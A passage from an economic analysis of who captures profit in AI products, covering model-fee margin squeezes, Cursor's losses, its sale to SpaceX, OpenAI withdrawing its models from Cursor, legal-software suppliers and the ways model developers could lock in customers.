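The independent maker cannot match the price of $10, because its costs are $14. This is a margin squeeze.

The squeeze also lowers the developer's own profit. While the independent maker had the customer, the developer collected $12 in fees for a service that cost it $4.80, a profit of $7.20. If it wins the same customer by charging $10, it earns only $3.20. It would have to charge $14 to earn as much as before, and at that price the independent maker could still break even. Charging $10 therefore makes sense only if the developer expects another gain, such as customers who would otherwise have used a rival's model, or a chance to raise the price once people depend on the product.

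A developer with no close competitor can take the profit more simply, by raising its fees. If it raises them by 50%, from $12 to $18, the independent maker has no profit left after paying $2 for everything else.

Competition between developers limits both tactics. If a second developer offers an equally good model for $8 per user, the maker's costs fall to $10 and it can match the squeeze price without a loss. If competition pushes the fee down to $4.80, the maker has the same costs as the developer's own product. A low fee protects the maker's profit from its suppliers but not from competing makers, which can also rent at $4.80.

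The size of a developer's cost advantage depends on how much of the product's price goes on model fees:

cost advantage as a share of the price = (model fees / price) × (1 − developer's cost / list price)

For the coding assistant this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36% of the price. A legal product that charges £300 per lawyer and pays £30 in model fees gives the developer an advantage of only 6%. Coding products are also more exposed because programmers respond more strongly than other buyers to a better model, so a maker that switches to a slightly weaker model to escape a squeeze may lose customers.

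Even without a deliberate squeeze, a product maker's costs stay high if its model suppliers do not cut prices. Palazzolo reports in *The Power of Defaults* that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly held their prices steady, which was hurting Cursor and other customers. Both companies were also courting makers of popular applications. The maker of an application with millions of users has some bargaining power because it can choose which model those users see first.

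### Cursor's growth and its losses

Cursor's history tests premise 4 in the field where the squeeze should be strongest. Four MIT students founded its maker, Anysphere, in 2022 and launched the editor in March 2023. According to Lekhi and Nguyen's *Cursor* (2025), written for an investment firm's research arm, the founders built the editor on the code of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's free editor, so programmers already knew how to use it. By December 2025, Cursor had more than a million daily users.

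Forbes' *Cursor Goes To War For AI Coding Dominance* (2026) reports that Cursor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $100 million at the start of 2025, more than $1 billion by November and more than $2 billion by early March 2026. The business news site The Information put it at $2.7 billion that spring.

Cursor's gross margin was much less impressive. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service:

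gross margin = (revenue − direct costs) / revenue

Cursor's gross margin was −23% in the quarter ending in January 2026, according to The Information. That quarter, Cursor spent $1.23 on providing the service for every dollar it earned, before paying for research or sales staff. By the spring, the margin had only recently turned positive. Narayanan and Kapur point out that enterprise software companies have kept gross margins of 75% or more for decades.

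The true margin may have been even lower. The Information reports that some start-ups, including Cursor, record some of their model costs as marketing. If a company earns $100 and spends $80 on models for paying users and $30 on models for people trying the product, its gross margin is −10%. Recording the $30 as marketing raises the gross margin to 20%, although the company still loses $10.

Flat subscriptions explain much of the loss. Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups, traced the largest losses to individual developers whose heavy use ran up Cursor's bills from Anthropic. In the $20 example, the average model fee of $12 could come from 90 light users who cost $8 each and 10 heavy users who cost $48 each. The company makes $900 on the light users and loses $300 on the heavy ones. If the heavy users start running agents all day and double their use, the loss on them grows to $780, and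 total profit falls from $600 to $120.

Large companies were better customers for Cursor. They paid partly per person and partly for what they used, so a heavy user brought in more revenue. Forbes reports that Cursor's business plans had positive margins while its consumer subscriptions had negative ones. One source said that Cursor had lost only one or two enterprise customers. But enterprise contracts made up only 13.6% of annualised revenue in November 2025. By March, about 60% came from businesses of all sizes, including start-ups on a plan that is easy to cancel.

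### Competing with Anthropic

In early 2025 Cursor was Anthropic's largest customer. Anthropic gave Cursor early access to models and used its feedback to improve them. Anthropic also showed Cursor a preview of Claude Code, whose plain text interface did not look like direct competition for Cursor's editor.

A year later, many programmers no longer wanted to edit code line by line. Claude Opus 4.5 could often complete a feature from a short description. In January 2026, Cursor's leaders called staff to a meeting titled "War Time". By February, Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion, more than Cursor's. That month, more than 90 employees of Valon, a mortgage-services company, cancelled their Cursor subscriptions and moved to Claude Code. Cursor's total revenue nevertheless doubled in the three months to March.

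Claude Code's price looks like a squeeze on rival product makers. According to a person cited by Forbes who had seen analyses of computing costs, a $200 monthly subscription could consume about $5,000 of computing. In 2025, Cursor had estimated up to $2,000. If the $5,000 is at list prices, and Anthropic's costs are 40% of those prices as in the example, Anthropic would lose $1,800 a month on such a customer. A product maker paying list prices and charging the same $200 would lose $4,800.

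These figures come from unnamed sources and partly from a competitor. They are also maximums, and most subscribers presumably use much less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* adds that outsiders do not know what Anthropic pays to run its models. The figures are therefore better evidence that Cursor faced a cheaper rival than that Anthropic was selling at a loss overall.

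### Cursor's own models

Cursor responded by training its own models, called Composer. About 20 researchers used Cursor's private data to adapt open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. By March 2026, Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model in the product and cost Cursor much less to run than Anthropic's large models. Cursor charged $3.50 per million input tokens for it, twice what users paid in Cursor for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex.

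In the $20 example, if the maker moves 30% of its use to a model that costs a third as much, its model costs fall from $12 to $9.60 and its profit rises from $6 to $8.40. This supports premise 4, because its usage records helped it keep more of the profit. But the maker used those records to train a replacement for the rented model, whereas the original argument was that a company could leave the model to others and rely on context.

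This strategy needs a good open-weight model to start from and enough computing power to train it. Cursor had the model but wanted more computing power.

### The sale to SpaceX

On 21 April 2026, SpaceX announced a deal that let it either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for joint work, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). SpaceX had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) explains that xAI's Grok models lagged behind their rivals, especially at writing code. In June, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

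SpaceX and Cursor had complementary assets. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* argues that SpaceX needed Cursor's code completions to build a competitive coding model, while Cursor got an owner that could finance its growth. When the sale closed on 14 August, Cursor (2026) said the main benefit was access to SpaceX's computers, which would let it train stronger models that were cheaper to run.

PitchBook calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue, based on revenue of $2 billion. Sacra used a later estimate of $4 billion and got 15 times. Sacra also put the gross margin at roughly −20%, whereas The Information reported that it had turned positive. Sacra's margin figure may be based on older accounts. By either calculation, Cursor's owners received a very high price for a business that had earned little or no gross profit.

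The people who built Cursor did capture value in a sense, since they received $60 billion in shares. But the price reflects what SpaceX expected to gain by combining Cursor with its own models and computers. Cursor had not shown that it could keep a comparable profit while renting models from its competitors.

### OpenAI withdraws its models

Two weeks after SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor with models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November 2026 as the last day and ruled out access to future models, including Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms, because Twitter had broken an earlier contract and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

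The research firm IDC sees a commercial reason for the withdrawal too. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) points out that Cursor produces many OpenAI answers to programming tasks, which SpaceX could use to train Grok, though nobody has accused Cursor itself of misusing them. The withdrawal also removes a leading alternative to OpenAI's own Codex.

Cursor had several ways to limit the damage. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic, although many people on social media doubted this. Developers could still use their own accounts to connect to OpenAI's supported models. Anthropic promised to keep supplying Claude and to increase the computing power behind it.

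By contrast, Anthropic had restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding product, when OpenAI moved to buy it. IDC suspects that Anthropic treated Cursor better because it needs SpaceX's computers. Sacra estimates that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for them. Cursor's access to Claude may therefore depend on its new owner's computers, which have nothing to do with the quality of its product.

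The law offers a product maker little help. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a supplier, but not those the supplier drops. A maker's best protection is a second model that does the work equally well and a harness that its staff have already tested with that model.

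### Legal products have two kinds of supplier

Makers of legal software rent models from developers and often license content from publishers. Both kinds of supplier, including the developer OpenAI and the publisher LexisNexis, now also sell directly to lawyers.

A publisher's share of the profit depends on how many alternatives each side has. Suppose a legal product earns £120 a month per lawyer before paying for content, and would earn £40 without it. If only one publisher has suitable content, it can charge up to £80. If two publishers have equivalent collections that cost £10 per lawyer to supply, competition pushes the fee towards £10 and the product maker keeps about £110. The fee rises back towards £80 if a publisher offers only one exclusive licence and the makers of several equally good products bid for it.

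Harvey could turn to other publishers, and LexisNexis can reach lawyers through other products. Outsiders don't know the fee, so they cannot calculate how the two companies divide the profit.

Law firms may keep more of the profit than product makers or model suppliers, because they hold the clients' documents and sign the advice. Kirkland & Ellis's reported investment in its own system suggests that at least one firm wants to keep that advantage for itself.

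### Salesforce and Fin

In customer service, Salesforce agreed in 2026 to pay $3.6 billion for Fin. Salesforce had the complementary assets, since its software stores customer records for many businesses. Fin had used open-source models, so it was less exposed than Cursor to a supplier raising its fees or ending a contract.

Tunguz took the price as evidence that the harness is a moat. Teece's theory suggests that the price may instead reflect how much more Fin's agent was worth to a company that already had the customers. An agent that would earn its maker $100 million a year might earn $500 million for a large software company that could sell it to five times as many businesses. If two such companies want to buy the agent, its maker can demand part of the extra $400 million, but a sole buyer can offer little more than the agent is worth to its maker.

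If Salesforce could have copied the harness in a few months, the harness alone would hardly have been worth $3.6 billion. Salesforce may have been paying for a harness that was slow to reproduce, for Fin's customers and staff, or to save time. The price is consistent with all three explanations, so it is weak evidence for any one.

### What owners of computing power earn

Part of what customers pay for an AI product passes through the model developer to the owners of chips and data centres. SpaceX is a useful comparison with Cursor because it now earns money from both computers and products. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. She attributes the increase partly to leases of computing power, Cursor, Grok and reported deals with Anthropic and Google.

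Renting computers to two competing model developers, Anthropic and Google, could earn SpaceX more than six times as much revenue as Cursor, one of the most successful LLM-based products. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's contract is worth $1.25 billion a month and Google's $920 million, which would total about $6.5 billion a quarter when both are fully running. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would bring in $1 billion a quarter.

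However, SpaceX has to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity out of its computing revenue. Its operating profit also includes rockets and satellites, so readers cannot work out the margin on computing from that figure.

Economists and analysts disagree about how the profit will be divided in the long run. Narayanan and Kapur cite Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, who expect it to go to hardware owners, because computing power is scarce, and to the companies that put AI to work inside organisations, leaving little for model developers. Narayanan and Kapur largely agree about who gains but expect the shortage of computing power to end.

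They do find two kinds of infrastructure business that have escaped thin margins. TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip manufacturing. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave by charging them to move data out, discounting committed spending, and offering services that work only on their own systems.

### How model developers could lock customers in

Narayanan and Kapur predict that model developers will follow enterprise software companies and sell products that customers find hard to leave. They have already started. ChatGPT has long brought in more revenue for OpenAI than renting out its models, and Claude Code became a multibillion-dollar business within a year. The essay describes several ways to keep customers, most of which have a weakness.

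| Method | How it works | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The product accumulates a company's history, document indexes and workflows | Much of the useful data sits in Salesforce, Workday or SAP |
| Add-ons | Other companies' additions make the product more useful | OpenAI's GPT store failed, and Claude's plugins are too simple to hold customers |
| Contracts | Customers commit to several years or pay in advance | Experienced buyers demand the right to move, and regulators can easily see such terms |
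| Habit | Staff learn one product and lose practice at working without it | The effects on people are poorly understood |
| Charging by result | The developer takes a fee for each problem solved | Results are hard to measure and easy to manipulate |

The last method would let a developer collect more of the value it creates, once customers are reluctant to leave. For instance, a fee for each support request resolved could be many times the cost of the tokens. But a customer could put three problems into one request, and the developer could close requests without solving them. Narayanan and Kapur think this kind of pricing is unlikely in the short term.

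Customers may also stay with a developer because they cannot judge its work. Few clients can tell whether a legal opinion was the best available, even after the case ends, so they choose lawyers by reputation. If companies buy AI advice in the same way, a rival may struggle to win them over with a product that is just as good and costs less.

The strongest lock-in would come from agents that work alongside a company's teams. Narayanan and Kapur cite Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, as perhaps the first such product from a major developer. After two years of use in an accounts department, an agent could have learned which invoices need a phone call and which manager approves exceptions. The company would lose that knowledge if it replaced the agent, unless the knowledge could be transferred.

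All this depends on the same context that product makers hoped would protect them. If the forecast is right, the makers have correctly identified a source of lasting profit but may lose it to their model suppliers. Narayanan and Kapur cite AI researcher Nathan Lambert's related prediction that leading developers will let their model-rental businesses decline to protect more profitable products. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra to Cursor fits this prediction, although OpenAI gave a different reason.

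### Companies that already have the customers

Model developers have to win business customers from companies that already serve them. Narayanan and Kapur accept that Microsoft and Google have an advantage here, because they can add AI to software that businesses already use. OpenAI and Anthropic often rent computers from the companies they compete with.

A bundled assistant can beat a better one that customers have to buy separately. If a company values the assistant in its office software at $10 per user and pays nothing extra for it, it would pay at most $2 for a rival assistant worth $12. A rival that spends $5 per user on computing would lose money at that price. The software's maker also has to pay to run its assistant, but it can recover that cost by raising the price of the whole package at the next renewal.

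Owners of business software can also restrict access to the records inside it, as Slack did in 2025. A model developer that wants to embed its agent in a company's work may then need permission from Salesforce or Microsoft, which sell competing agents. Hydari and Muzaffar warn that specialist software faces the opposite danger, because the owner of a general assistant can replace the products connected to it.

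Open connections between products could keep any of these companies from taking most of the profit. If customers can replace the agent that coordinates their software as easily as a model, Narayanan and Kapur expect more of the value to go to those customers and to the firms they hire to connect their systems.
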